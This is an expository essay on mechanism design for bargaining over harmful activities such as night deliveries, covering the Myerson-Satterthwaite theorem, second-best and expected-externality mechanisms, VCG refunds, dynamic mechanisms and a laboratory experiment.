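Removing the right to refuse would not solve the problem if truth must be a dominant strategy. If the city could compel all four parties to take part, it could levy 11.25 on each to cover the deficit of 45. But the size of the deficit depends on the reports, and a levy that rises with a party's own report gives that party a reason to misreport. In the late 1970s, Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved that if truth is a dominant strategy and the decision is always efficient, no set of levies can make the payments sum to zero for every list of reports, even when nobody may leave.

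A case with two parties shows why. An operator would gain g from some activity and a resident would lose h, where each could take any value in some range. While the decision stays the same, the operator's payment can't depend on its own report. Allowing the activity must raise that payment by exactly h, because the operator should want the activity when g is just above h and not when g is just below. So the operator pays a(h) without the activity and a(h) + h with it, where the levy a(h) may depend only on the resident's report. By the same argument, the resident receives b(g) without the activity and b(g) + g with it.

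Now compare a loss of 10 with a loss of 30, and let the books balance in every case.

- If the gain is 20, the activity goes ahead only when the loss is 10. Balance requires a(10) + 10 = b(20) + 20 and a(30) = b(20), so a(10) is larger than a(30) by 10.
- If the gain is 40, the activity goes ahead in both cases. Balance requires a(10) + 10 = b(40) + 40 and a(30) + 30 = b(40) + 40, so a(10) is larger than a(30) by 20.

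Both cannot be true, so no levies work.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, credit Vickrey with a result of this kind for trade. They also note that d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet showed efficiency and a balanced budget are compatible if honesty only has to be each party's best strategy on average, which is the Bayesian standard. But a party that already knows its own type may expect to lose by taking part. This left open whether any efficient mechanism could meet the Bayesian standard, balance its budget and still be voluntary.

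### The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem

The theorem concerns one seller, one buyer and a single object, and it applies directly to a harmful activity. A resident with a right to quiet is the seller, the operator is the buyer, and the object is her permission. If she gives it, she loses h and the operator gains g.

Myerson and Satterthwaite assume that each side knows only its own figure, and that g and h are statistically independent. Each figure has positive probability density throughout its own interval. Both sides are risk neutral, with utility linear in money. If the two intervals overlap, so that nobody can tell in advance whether the activity is worthwhile, then no mechanism can be efficient, Bayesian incentive compatible and individually rational without an outside subsidy. By the revelation principle, this result applies to the equilibria of every bargaining protocol.

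In the standard example, g and h are each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The proof adds up the payments needed to get the agents to report their values truthfully.

Under an efficient mechanism, a resident with loss h sees the activity go ahead with probability 1 − h, the chance that g is larger than h. Take another resident whose loss is smaller by a tiny amount ε. She could report h. She would then get everything the first resident gets, and would also save ε each time the activity went ahead. To keep her honest, the mechanism has to leave her better off than the first resident by at least ε(1 − h). Adding up these increments from a loss of 1 down to a loss of h gives every resident an expected net gain of at least

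(1 − h)²/2,

which averages 1/6 over all values of h. An operator with a large gain can likewise imitate one with a smaller gain, so it needs at least g²/2, which also averages 1/6. The two sides together need 1/3. The activity itself yields only 1/6 on average, even when it always goes ahead at the right times, and somebody outside has to provide the remaining 1/6.

For other distributions, let G(t) be the probability that the gain is below t, and H(t) the probability that the loss is below t. The smallest subsidy is then

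∫ (1 − G(t)) H(t) dt,

taken from the lowest possible gain to the highest possible loss. When the two ranges coincide, this equals the entire average surplus. VCG with a veto would also need exactly that much for two parties, since (n − 1)S is S when n is 2. Relaxing honesty from "whatever the others report" to "on average" therefore saves nothing here.

The impossibility result depends on its assumptions. If the loss is never above 40 and the gain never below 50, a fixed price of 45 satisfies everybody. The result also assumes positive density throughout each range of values, and it can fail without it. In an example that Myerson and Satterthwaite give, the seller's value is 1 or 4 and the buyer's is 0 or 3, and a price of 2 produces a sale exactly when a sale is worthwhile. But bargaining can also fail when there are few possible values, as it does in Myerson's sale, which has only two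 on each side.

The assumption that utility is linear in money is more doubtful for people than for firms. *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, by Garratt and Pycia, shows that efficient trade becomes possible if the parties are sufficiently risk-averse, or if the object's value to them depends strongly enough on their wealth. Its mechanism allocates the object partly by lottery, with odds that depend on the parties' reports. Risk aversion and wealth effects could be large for a resident accepting payment for lost sleep, but they are probably small for two companies bargaining over a $15 surplus.

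The theorem also takes the default outcome as given, and Segal and Whinston (2016) study how much a different allocation of rights can help. For negotiations over building refits, Ghoroghi concludes that researchers should ask which property to relax and what is lost by relaxing it. In the uniform example, the loss from relaxing efficiency can be calculated exactly.

### What the second-best mechanism gives up

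The second-best mechanism has the largest expected total gain of all truthful, voluntary and balanced mechanisms. Finding it requires counting the full cost of each additional deal. If the mechanism lets a resident with a high loss give permission, every resident with a lower loss can imitate her, so it has to pay them more too. In the uniform example, this raises the effective cost of permission from h to 2h. Likewise, an operator with gain g can contribute only 2g − 1, because charging operators with low gains less means charging those with higher gains less too. The mechanism pays for itself if 2g − 1 − 2h averages at least zero over the deals that go ahead, which means that the gain minus the loss, g − h, must average at least 1/2 over those deals.

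Under the efficient rule, the deals that go ahead are worth only 1/3 on average, less than the required 1/2, so the mechanism has to drop the least valuable ones. If the activity goes ahead only when g − h is at least c, the average value of a deal is c + (1 − c)/3, which reaches 1/2 when c is 1/4. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no other rule does better.

| Rule | Activity goes ahead when | Share of all cases | Average total gain | Outside money |
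|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient | g > h | 1/2 | 1/6 (0.167) | Subsidy of 1/6 |
| Second-best | g − h ≥ 1/4 | 9/32 | 9/64 (0.141) | None |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | g ≥ 1/2 ≥ h | 1/4 | 1/8 (0.125) | None |
| Broker's most profitable rule | g − h ≥ 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/12 (0.083) | Broker keeps 1/24 |

The second-best mechanism achieves 84% of the efficient gain even though it blocks 44% of all worthwhile deals, because the deals it blocks are the small ones. This is a mild failure if the goal is total value, but a severe one for an operator with a modest but useful project.

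The fixed price does surprisingly well. It is crude, but honesty is a dominant strategy under it, and it still achieves 75%.

In the last row, a for-profit broker runs the only channel through which the two sides can deal. The broker earns the most by offering the resident g − 1/2 for her permission and offering that permission to the operator for h + 1/2. This blocks three quarters of the worthwhile deals, and the broker keeps half of the gain from the rest. A company that charges for use of its negotiation platform would have similar incentives.

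### Splitting the difference

The second-best mechanism does not have to be a direct one. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson studied a game in which each side writes down a price without seeing the other's. If the operator's bid is at least the resident's asking price, the activity goes ahead and the operator pays the resident the average of the two prices. Otherwise the activity does not go ahead and no money changes hands.

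As in Myerson's sale, splitting the difference gives both sides a reason to shade their figures. In one equilibrium the strategies are linear:

resident asks (2/3)h + 1/4, operator bids (2/3)g + 1/12.

To check the operator's side, note that these asking prices are spread evenly between 1/4 and 11/12. Suppose the operator raises its bid b by a tiny amount. It gains new deals with residents who ask almost exactly b, each worth g − b. It also pays half the increase on every deal it would have made anyway, and the number of those is proportional to b − 1/4. The two effects cancel when

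g − b = (b − 1/4)/2,

which gives b = (2/3)g + 1/12. The resident's calculation is the mirror image.

The bid reaches the asking price exactly when g − h is at least 1/4, which is the second-best rule. With a gain of 0.9 and a loss of 0.3, the operator bids 0.68, the resident asks 0.45, and they settle at about 0.57. With a gain of 0.6 and a loss of 0.4, the operator bids 0.48 and the resident asks 0.52, so the deal fails even though it would produce a net gain of 0.2. No other voluntary bargaining procedure has an equilibrium with a higher average gain.

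Bargaining can easily do worse, because the same game has an equilibrium in which the resident always asks 1 and the operator always bids 0. No deal happens, and neither side can gain by changing its price alone. The 84% figure also applies to the uniform distribution and is not a general estimate of how well bargaining works.

### Why a long street never agrees

Having more participants makes efficient agreement harder when each one holds a veto, although it helps in ordinary markets. *Pollution claim settlements under private information* (Rob, 1989) studies a polluter settling claims with the people it harms. *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (Mailath and Postlewaite, 1990) studies any yes-or-no decision that needs everyone's consent. It proves that with independent types and under "very mild conditions", the probability of agreeing to an efficient proposal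 goes to zero as the number of parties grows.

Suppose n households line the lorries' route. Each independently has a 1 in 4 chance of losing $40 a night and otherwise loses nothing. Only the household knows its own loss, but everyone knows that the firms gain $20 per household. The average loss is $10 per household, so when n is large, night deliveries are almost certain to be worthwhile.

Let Q be the overall chance that the mechanism allows night deliveries, and let Q₄₀ be the chance for a household that reports a loss of 40. A household that really would lose 40 signs only if it expects to receive at least 40 × Q₄₀. A household that loses nothing could make the same report and collect the same payment, so it needs at least as much to be honest. Every household therefore costs at least 40 × Q₄₀, and the firms can pay at most 20 × Q for each. The budget can balance only if

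Q₄₀ ≤ Q/2.

So each household's complaint has to cut the chance of night deliveries at least in half. That is possible on a street of two or three households, but on a street of a hundred, a single complaint almost never changes an efficient decision. A household then has almost nothing to lose by exaggerating, and the official owes everybody 40 out of a budget of 20. To make complaints matter, the mechanism has to allow the lorries only when unusually few households complain. On average, at most 1 household in 8 can complain in those cases, although the expected share is 1 in 4. Such cases become rarer as the number of households grows.

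| Households | How often night deliveries create value | Most often a truthful, voluntary, self-financing mechanism can allow them |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 89% | 47% |
| 40 | 99.9% | 7% |
| 100 | Almost always | 0.3% |

If the firms gained more than $40 per household, they could pay every household $40 without asking about its loss. The problem arises when the gain per household is above the average loss but below the largest loss a household could plausibly claim. Mailath and Postlewaite also give an example in which everybody knows that approving the deal is efficient, yet the probability of approval still goes to zero.

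The assumption that households' private information is independent is questionable. Pesendorfer (1998) points out in *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information* that people often form their views of a polluting plant from the same evidence, as they did when scientists found that chlorofluorocarbons damage the ozone layer. An official who has seen ninety-nine households' reports therefore knows a good deal about the hundredth household's loss, which weakens each household's bargaining position. In Pesendorfer's model, no household ever has to pay anything, and large groups can reach the efficient decision if the budget has to balance only on average.

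To achieve this in the version with two possible losses, Pesendorfer's cheapest scheme pays the high-loss households only if every household reports a high loss. A low-loss household thinks this unlikely, so it isn't tempted to report a high loss. On a long street, each high-loss household would accept a real disturbance in return for a very small chance of a very large sum. The scheme assumes that people are indifferent to such risk, and it gives everyone a reason to agree beforehand to report a high loss. Pesendorfer's more cautious result seems more useful: if the budget has to balance every time, the chance of agreement in a large group is still above zero. The theorems of Rob and of Mailath and Postlewaite are therefore best read as warnings about losses that differ for personal reasons, such as how lightly someone sleeps, and less about cases where the same measurable noise hurts everybody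 about equally.

### A test with people

So far, the party causing the harm has needed permission. Peter Klibanoff and Jonathan Morduch analysed the opposite default in 1995. Suppose a firm has the right to decide whether to make its loading dock quieter. Everyone knows how much the neighbour would benefit and that the work is worthwhile for the two of them together. Only the firm knows whether the work would pay for itself, in which case the firm would do it without being paid. Bargaining still fails when the externality is small, because the neighbour is reluctant to pay for something she may get free unless the benefit to her is large.

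*Contracting under asymmetric information and externalities* (Nieken and Schmitz, 2023) tested this with 320 students in Karlsruhe. Player A could carry out a project worth either +6 or −10 to A, with equal odds, and only A knew which. The project was worth 14 to player B in half the sessions and 24 in the other half, and both players knew B's value. If they reached no agreement, A decided alone. Each student played eight rounds, each with a new partner.

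In theory, the project can always go ahead only if B's benefit is at least 20. For it to go ahead in both states, B has to pay the same amount in each, because A would otherwise claim whichever state paid more. That amount has to be at least 10 to cover A's loss in the bad state. B will pay at most half of her benefit, because she would get the project free half the time anyway. If her benefit is 24, she will pay up to 12, which is enough, but if it is 14, she will pay only up to 7.

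When B's benefit is 14, the theory also limits how often the project can go ahead in the bad state. Suppose that when A reports the bad state, the project goes ahead with probability q and B pays 10q on average, just enough to cover A's expected loss. In the good state, A could make the same report and collect 16q (6q from the project and 10q from B). A gets 6 from the project by reporting honestly, so B has to pay at least 16q − 6 to make honesty as profitable as lying. Compared with no agreement, B gains 4q in the bad state, and since the states are equally likely, she will give up at most 4q in the good one. So 16q − 6 can be at most 4q, which means q can be at most 1/2.

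Some pairs played an ultimatum game, in which B made one take-it-or-leave-it offer. The others had three minutes to exchange binding offers and chat messages as they liked. In the good state, the project went ahead at least 94% of the time under every treatment. The bad state separated them:

| Treatment | Theory, bad state | Observed, bad state |
|---|---|---|
| One offer, benefit 14 | 0% | 9% |
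| One offer, benefit 24 | 100% | 51% |
| Free bargaining, benefit 14 | At most 50% | 56% |
| Free bargaining, benefit 24 | Up to 100% | 69% |

The results were fairly consistent with the impossibility result. With the small benefit, the success rate under free bargaining was only slightly above the theoretical limit, and with 160 observations the difference could be due to chance. More surprisingly, people often failed when theory allowed them to succeed. When B could make only one offer, 19% of the offers with the large benefit were below 10, so A could not accept them in the bad state without a loss. Nieken and Schmitz attribute most of these offers to error, and they became rarer with practice. A also rejected 38% of offers of 11 in the bad state. Accepting would have left A with 1 and B with 13, and some students evidently preferred to get nothing. A accepted every offer of 12 or more,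 which suggests that the students' dislike of inequality was mild. In the last four rounds, the success rate with the large benefit rose to 61% with a single offer and 81% with free bargaining.

Free bargaining clearly did better than a single offer in the bad state, but the experiment can't show how much of this was due to talking, because the free treatments also let A make offers and let both sides revise them. When the benefit was 14 and A made the first offer in the good state, A asked for 12, the equal split for the bad state, in 49% of cases. A was therefore often pretending to be in the bad state. B learned to be suspicious and rejected many equal-split offers from players who were telling the truth. Deals were more likely when A said outright that the state was bad and appealed to honesty and trust, and less likely when A talked about fairness or sent many messages. These are correlations,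 and long arguments may result from a failing negotiation rather than cause it to fail.

In an earlier experiment by Kathleen Valley and colleagues, which Nieken and Schmitz describe, both sides had private information and submitted sealed prices. Letting them talk beforehand could increase the share of efficient outcomes. Theory explains only part of such gains: talk can move people from a bad equilibrium to a better one, but if it takes them past the second-best limit, some of them must be more honest than their interests require.

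## What can be achieved by giving up one of these requirements?

The designer of a negotiation mechanism has to relax one of the requirements, and the honesty requirement is a natural one to relax first. If honesty only has to be each agent's best strategy on average, rather than in every case, the budget can balance exactly.

### Honest on average

In the uniform example, where the operator's gain g and the resident's loss h are each spread evenly between 0 and 1, VCG charges the operator the resident's actual loss. The expected-externality mechanism charges it the average loss that its report causes. An operator that reports g gets the activity whenever h is below g, so it pays the resident

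∫₀ᵍ h dh = g²/2,

whatever she reports. Her report affects the operator too. If she reports h, the activity goes ahead when g is above h, which gives the operator ∫ₕ¹ g dg = (1 − h²)/2 on average. The mechanism credits her with this amount, and the operator pays that as well. All the money passes from one party to the other, so the budget balances for every pair of reports.

To check that honesty pays, suppose an operator with gain g reports r. It gets the activity with probability r and expects to end up with

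rg − r²/2 − 1/3,

where 1/3 is the average of the resident's credit, which the operator's report can't change. The expression is largest at r = g. A resident with loss h who reports r expects −h(1 − r) + (1 − r²)/2 + 1/6, which is largest at r = h.

With n parties, let eᵢ(rᵢ) be the average total value that the others get from the decision when party i reports rᵢ. Party i receives eᵢ(rᵢ), and the others fund it in equal shares, so party i pays

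pᵢ(r) = −eᵢ(rᵢ) + (1/(n − 1)) Σⱼ≠ᵢ eⱼ(rⱼ).

Kenneth Arrow constructed the same mechanism independently of d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, as Novikov notes. In the example, it conflicts with voluntary participation. An honest operator expects g²/2 − 1/3, so an operator whose gain is 0 pays 1/3 on average for nothing and would prefer no deal and no activity. The resident expects (1 − h)²/2 + 1/6, so she can always spare 1/6. If she returns that to the operator as a fixed sum, an operator with zero gain is still 1/6 short, which is exactly the subsidy that the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem requires.

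The conflict disappears if the parties sign before they learn their own figures, for example when a lease begins. If the resident hands back a fixed 1/4, each side expects to gain 1/12. *Optimal Decision-Making With Minimal Waste* (Cavallo, 2006) describes the mechanism as voluntary only when judged at this early stage. The contract then has to bind an operator that later finds its gain is 0.

The mechanism also works only if everyone has the same, correct beliefs about the probabilities of different gains and losses. Suppose the operator has learned that the resident's loss is never above 1/2, but the payment formula is still based on a loss of anything up to 1. If the operator reports r, where r is at most 1/2, the activity goes ahead with probability 2r, but the operator still pays only r²/2. Its best report is therefore twice its true gain, up to a maximum of 1/2. With a gain of 0.2 it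 reports 0.4, and if the loss is 0.3, the activity goes ahead and destroys 0.1 of value. Under VCG the same knowledge would not help the operator, because it would pay the actual loss.

An official could try to estimate the odds from past reports. Cavallo warns that this can cause serious incentive problems. A party would distort its current report to get a better formula later.

### Sharing the right

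So far the default has been no activity. Suppose instead that a city ordinance allows night deliveries on alternate nights unless the parties agree otherwise. If the talks fail, the activity runs at half intensity, the operator gets g/2 and the resident loses h/2. Keep the expected-externality mechanism, but have the resident hand back a fixed 1/2. The operator's net payment to her becomes

g²/2 + (1 − h²)/2 − 1/2 = (g² − h²)/2.

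The operator now expects g²/2 + 1/6, which exceeds g/2 by at least 1/24, with the smallest margin at g = 1/2. The resident expects h²/2 − h + 1/6, which also exceeds −h/2 by at least 1/24. Together, these minimum margins total 1/12. So the mechanism is efficient, balanced and acceptable to both parties, and each does best on average by reporting honestly.

If residents have a right to quiet, operators must buy permission to make noise, so operators have a reason to understate their gain and residents have a reason to overstate their harm. If the two sides instead control alternate nights, an operator might buy the resident's quiet nights or sell its own. Understating its gain would then help it as a buyer but hurt it as a seller. *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* (Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer, 1987) shows the same effect for partners who must decide which of them keeps a jointly owned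 asset. The partner hardest to satisfy is the one who expects, on average, to be neither buyer nor seller, and that partner doesn't need to be paid to be honest because it has no incentive to lie.

Cramton and colleagues proved that if the partners' values are independent draws from the same distribution, an equal partnership can always dissolve efficiently and a sole owner can never sell efficiently. In the example, with a default intensity of q, the amount to spare is

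q − q² − 1/6.

It is −1/6 when q is 0 and positive when q is between about 0.21 and 0.79. This matches the maximum share of 79% that Cramton and colleagues report for two partners with uniform values. With 200 partners, one can own up to 88%.

They also turned the mechanism into a bidding game. The highest bidder gets the asset, and each partner pays its own bid minus the average of the others' bids. Partners with unequal shares first exchange fixed side-payments that depend on the distribution of values, but equal partners need none. With two partners and uniform values, each bids half the square of its value, which reproduces the payment (g² − h²)/2. The official doesn't need to know the distribution here, but the bidders still do.

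If g is 0.8 and h is 0.4, the bids are 0.32 and 0.08, the lorries run every night and the operator pays the resident 0.24. Compared with alternate nights, the operator gains 0.16 and the resident 0.04. But if g is 0.5 and h is still 0.4, the operator pays only 0.045 for extra nights that do the resident 0.2 of harm. Taking part was the right choice given what she knew, but because she can lose, the rules have to bind her before she sees the operator's bid.

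Many partnership contracts use a simpler rule, in which one partner names a price and the other chooses whether to buy or sell at it. The partner who names the price moves it away from their true value to get a better deal. In the example, an operator with a gain of 0.9 would name 0.7, and a resident with a loss of 0.8 would then buy the operator's nights when she should have sold her own. On average, this rule gives the nights to the wrong party one time in eight.

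Sole ownership and equal shares are only two of the possible defaults. *A simple status quo that ensures participation* (Segal and Whinston, 2011) shows that everyone will take part if the default is a lottery that gives each decision the same probability as the mechanism does. If fixed payments are set so that each party pays zero on average, a party could ignore its true type and report one drawn at random from the commonly known distribution of its types. It would then face the same lottery over decisions as under the default, independent of its true type, and also pay zero on average. Reporting honestly is at least as good for the party as reporting at random, so taking part is at least as good as the default.

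In the uniform example, the efficient decision allows the activity half the time, so the right default is half intensity. If the resident's loss were never above 1/2, the right default would be to allow it three nights in four.

Replacing the lottery with a fixed compromise is safe if each party's utility is convex in the decision, meaning that the compromise is no better for anyone than the lottery. Running the lorries on alternate nights meets this condition. Running half the lorries every night might not, because the resident might sleep through most of them. She would then have a better fallback than the theorem assumes, and could refuse.

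On a long street where night deliveries almost always create value, the default that secures participation is to allow them almost every night. Agreement is then easy mainly because there is little left to negotiate, and the households bear the harm. Even in the two-party case, a resident with a loss of 1 averages −1/3, which is better than the −1/2 she would get from alternate nights but much worse than quiet. Sharing the right solves the information problem, but taking half of the right from her still has to be justified.

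Some rights make efficient bargaining impossible. In *Property Rights and the Efficiency of Bargaining*, Segal and Whinston identify a type of party that causes this. Its participation doesn't change the efficient decision, and when it stays out, it is the worst type the others could face. Under a right to quiet, an operator with a gain of 0 is such a type. Under a right to alternate nights, no party is, because a refusal leads to neither "every night" nor "no nights".

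They also study liability rules, which let the operator act without permission if it pays fixed damages. With damages of 1/2 and no further bargaining, the operator acts whenever g is above 1/2. The average total gain is 1/8, the same as with a voluntary price of 1/2, but a resident who loses 0.9 has to accept 0.5 in damages.

How much each party values the default, which applies if they reach no deal, can also be private. The parties may all know that any settlement beats a lawsuit without knowing how bad a lawsuit would be for the other side. Efficient and voluntary mechanisms often exist in such cases. However, *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (van Damme and Lang, 2024) shows that if the parties can transfer money and every combination of types is possible, no such mechanism can give a party more on average because it has a better default. If claiming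 a good default earned a better settlement, everyone would claim one. Negotiation handbooks advise people to improve their alternatives to a deal, but when those alternatives are private, this can work only if some negotiations break down.

### Handing back the surplus

When nobody has a veto, VCG never runs a deficit in the night-deliveries example and often collects a surplus, such as the 60 that the firms pay. The official can't always return the whole surplus while keeping honesty a dominant strategy, but can return part of it if each party's refund depends only on the others' reports.

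Cavallo's rule gives each of the n parties

(1/n) × (the smallest total VCG payment possible, given the others' reports).

The actual total is at least as large as each of these minimums, so the refunds never cause a deficit. If a single prize goes to the highest bidder, the minimum is the second-highest of the others' bids. Cavallo works through a case with four claimants who value the prize at 10, 8, 5 and 4. The winner pays 8. The top two each get back 5/4 and the bottom two get 8/4, so 6.5 of the 8, or 81%, returns to the group. Writing V₂ and V₃ for the second and third bids, the amount lost is

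(2/n)(V₂ − V₃),

which is at worst a share 2/n of the payment, when the third bid is zero.

Guo and Conitzer (2009), in *Worst-case optimal redistribution of VCG payments in multi-unit auctions*, improved on this by basing each refund on a weighted sum of the others' bids, with weights that make the worst case as mild as possible. For a single prize, the share lost is never more than

(n − 1)/(2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1).

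In a lecture on that paper, Guo (2009) compared the two rules. The worst-case loss falls from 40% to 27% with five bidders, and from 20% to 1.8% with ten. No other deterministic rule has a better worst case if it must treat bidders alike, be efficient, make honesty a dominant strategy and never run a deficit. Allowing the rule to leave some bidders worse off for taking part wouldn't improve the worst case.

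Refunds are smaller for shared decisions. Suppose the official knows that the firms can only gain from night deliveries and the residents can only lose. The warehouse's minimum is zero, because VCG would have collected nothing if it had reported a gain of 0, so it gets no refund. The carrier's minimum is 15, so it gets back 3.75. The first resident gets back 1.25 on a minimum of 5, and the second gets back 2.50 on a minimum of 10. The group recovers only 7.50 of the 60 collected, which leaves the four parties 37.50 worse off than with day deliveries. If the official can't rule out that a resident likes lorries or that a firm dislikes night work, all four minimums are zero and nobody gets a refund. Cavallo proves in general that no refund is possible when there are no limits on what people might want.

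The closest model in the literature has n people deciding whether to build a bridge that costs 1. Each person values the bridge at 0 to 1, and if they don't build it, each keeps 1/n of the money. Naroditskiy, Guo and colleagues (2012), in *Redistribution of VCG Payments in Public Project Problems*, note that plain VCG guarantees the group 1/n of the achievable total and that Cavallo's rule never returns anything. They found the best rule for three people, which guarantees 2/3 of that total.

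Guo (2026) proved in *Asymptotically Optimal Public Project Redistribution without Bounded Precision* that the guarantee approaches 100% as the group grows, which had been an open question. An ideal refund would depend on how far the reported values fall short of the cost, but an agent's refund may not depend on its own report. Guo's mechanism replaces that report with one drawn at random from the others, then estimates the error this causes, then the error of that estimate, and so on. A small extra charge covers the remaining error.

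The loss shrinks in proportion to 1/log log n. For a million people, log log n is only about 2.6, so the theorem establishes what is possible in the limit but gives little guidance for a street of a hundred households. An older rule guarantees (n + 1)/(2n), which is just over half for large groups. In the model, the mechanism can also compel people to take part.

With veto rights, VCG runs a deficit, so there is no surplus to refund. Refunds also attract people who have no stake in the decision. In Cavallo's example, a fifth claimant who bids 0 would collect 1.60, and one of the original four could collect the same amount by bidding 0 under a false name.

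### Leaving someone out

Boi Faltings proposed a different way to balance the budget, which Cavallo describes. The mechanism excludes some parties from the decision and pays them the surplus it collects from the rest. If it excludes one party, chosen at random, nobody can affect who is excluded or the size of their own refund, so honesty remains a dominant strategy. With the four claimants, the prize goes to the wrong one only if the draw excludes the one who values it at 10. The group keeps 9.5 on average, compared with 8.5 under Cavallo's refunds, even though the decision is sometimes inefficient.

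When n claimants compete for a single prize, random exclusion loses at most 1/n of the highest value on average. With five claimants this is 20%, which is better than the 27% worst case for the best refunds. With ten claimants it is 10%, which is much worse than the 1.8% worst case for the best refunds.

In the night-delivery example, the lorries stay in the daytime if either firm is left out and move to the night if either resident is. The average total gain is 7.50, half of the possible 15. But if the residents' losses were 60 and 55, leaving out either resident would allow a move that causes a net loss of 25. The rule would then balance the budget by ignoring someone's harm, the same mistake the two firms' agents made when they negotiated alone.

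The loss from the mistake can never exceed the excluded party's own stake, because the decision is the best one for everybody else. An official who knows beforehand which party has little at stake can limit the loss by excluding that party. The extreme case is giving the surplus to the city, which has no stake.

A fixed price is another way to give up some efficiency. It prevents a worthwhile deal only when the gain and the loss are both above or both below the price. If the official knows that both are between 40 and 60, a price of 50 never prevents a deal whose gain exceeds the loss by more than 10.

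Competition can make the loss smaller still. Suppose four operators would gain 90, 70, 50 and 30 from access to one street each, and four streets would lose 20, 40, 45 and 80. Three deals are worthwhile. A double auction that Preston McAfee proposed in 1992 first tries a single price of 55, the midpoint of the fourth pair's values, 30 and 80. This is too high for the third operator, so the auction drops the third pair, charges the first two operators 50 each and pays the first two streets 45 each. Everyone does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others do, and nobody takes part at a loss. The dropped deal was worth 5 of the 105 in possible gains, and the auction keeps another 10, the difference between what it charges and what it pays. It never drops more than one efficient deal. Cramton and colleagues cite a related calculation by Thomas Gresik and Mark Satterthwaite, which found that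 with uniform values and six traders on each side, 99.31% of the gains from trade are achievable.

The auction works only if the operators see the streets as interchangeable and the residents of each street act as a single participant. If lorries bound for one street also wake people on the next, the price doesn't include the loss to those neighbours.

### When the parties will meet again

Agents that manage a loading bay will negotiate many times, with new private information each time. Tonight's decision may also change what is possible tomorrow. Dirk Bergemann and Juuso Välimäki's *The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism* (2010) extends VCG to this setting by charging each party for the present and future losses that its report causes the others today. Suppose a carrier's heavy lorries would cost the others 20 tonight and crack the road surface, costing them another 15 tomorrow. If a dollar tomorrow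 counts as 0.9 of a dollar today, the carrier pays

20 + 0.9 × 15 = 33.50.

Each party then does best by reporting honestly in every period, whatever the others currently know, as long as the others also report honestly. The mechanism needs a model of how each party's circumstances will develop, and its budget, like VCG's, is unbalanced.

Susan Athey and Ilya Segal's *An Efficient Dynamic Mechanism* (2013) balances the budget in every period. Repeating the expected-externality mechanism doesn't work if types persist, because the resident's credit depends on what everyone expects of the operator, and the operator's earlier reports shape those expectations. The operator could then understate its gain this week to lower what it owes her next week. Athey and Segal instead pay each party for the change that its latest report makes to the others' expected future value. If that party is honest,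 these changes average zero relative to what everyone already expected. The operator can't shift that average through its earlier reports, so it has no reason to distort them.

Repetition can also make participation voluntary. Take the uniform example with new, independent figures every night, a default of no activity and the fixed repayment of 1/4. Each side gains 1/12 on an average night. On its worst night, an operator with a gain of 0 or a resident with a loss of 1 expects to lose 1/12. If refusing once ends the arrangement for good, and δ is the weight of tomorrow relative to today, both stay as long as

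(δ/(1 − δ)) × 1/12 ≥ 1/12,

which means δ must be at least 1/2. If a party can also see its bill and walk away without paying, the condition is stricter. The largest bill is 3/4, so δ has to be at least 0.9. Athey and Segal prove a general result of this kind for sufficiently patient parties.

The calculation assumes that gains and losses vary from night to night. If a light sleeper's loss is always 1, the repeated negotiation is for her just one negotiation with larger stakes, and the original impossibility result applies again. Repetition is therefore most useful for a carrier whose schedule varies and least useful for neighbors whose losses stay the same.

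### The mechanisms compared

All the mechanisms below assume that each party knows its own gain or loss. S is the total surplus from a deal.

| Mechanism | When honesty is best | Budget | Voluntary | Efficient | What the rules or parties need to know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCG without vetoes | Always | Often a surplus | Not for those harmed | Yes | Only the reports |
| VCG with vetoes | Always | Deficit of (n − 1)S | Yes | Yes | Only the reports |
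| Expected externality | On average | Balanced | Only before parties learn their types | Yes | Shared, correct odds |
| Expected externality with a shared right | On average | Balanced | Yes, on average | Yes | Shared odds and a suitable default |
| VCG with refunds | Always | Smaller surplus | Not for those harmed | Yes | Limits on possible values |
| One party left out | Always | Balanced | Not for those harmed | No, but the error is at most that party's stake | Ideally, who has little at stake |
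| Fixed price | Always | Balanced | Yes | No, 75% in the uniform example | Roughly where gains and losses lie |
| Second-best mechanism | On average | Balanced | Yes, on average | No, 84% in the uniform example | Shared, correct odds |
| McAfee's double auction | Always | Small surplus or balanced | Yes | All but at most one deal | Only the reports, from many similar traders |
| Dynamic pivot | Each period, if others are honest | As under VCG | As under VCG | Yes | How types change over time |
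| Athey and Segal's mechanism | On average, each period | Balanced | If parties are patient and types change enough | Yes | Shared odds and how types change |

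## What if only the party causing the harm knows how large it is?

Every mechanism in the last section depends on what the residents know about their own losses. When only the carrier knows whether it will send quiet electric lorries or old diesels, the residents have nothing useful to report.

### A charge of one half

This version of the uniform example differs only in that the operator knows both its own gain g and the resident's loss h, and the resident knows neither.

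Whatever rules the official writes, the operator ends up choosing among options, each consisting of a probability q that the activity goes ahead and a payment t. An option is worth

qg − t

to the operator, and h does not appear in this expression. An operator with a gain of 0.6 and a harm of 0.1 therefore ranks the options exactly as an operator with a gain of 0.6 and a harm of 0.9 does. Both make the same choice, although the activity would create 0.5 of value in one case and destroy 0.3 in the other.

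The only way around this is to make the operator indifferent between going ahead and not. If everybody knew that g was 0.6, the official could charge exactly 0.6 and ask the operator to go ahead only when h was below 0.6. The operator would have no reason to disobey. But when g is private, the operator's gain might instead be 0.61, and then it would profit from going ahead at that charge whatever h was.

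The official can therefore do no better than judge the activity by its average harm. A charge of 1/2 makes the operator go ahead when g is above 1/2, and the average total gain is

∫ (g − 1/2) dg from 1/2 to 1 = 1/8.

If the decision could depend on h, the average would be 1/6. Under the charge, one decision in four is wrong. Half of these mistakes allow a harmful activity, and the other half block a worthwhile one.

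The loss from the official's ignorance depends on how uncertain the harm is. In the table, g stays between 0 and 1 while the largest possible harm varies.

| Largest possible harm | Best charge | Average gain with that charge | Average gain if the official knew h | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.4513 | 0.4517 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.281 | 0.292 | 3.6% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.167 | 25% |
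| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.083 | 100% |

In the last row, the average harm equals the largest possible gain, so the best charge stops the activity, even though the gain would exceed the harm one time in four.

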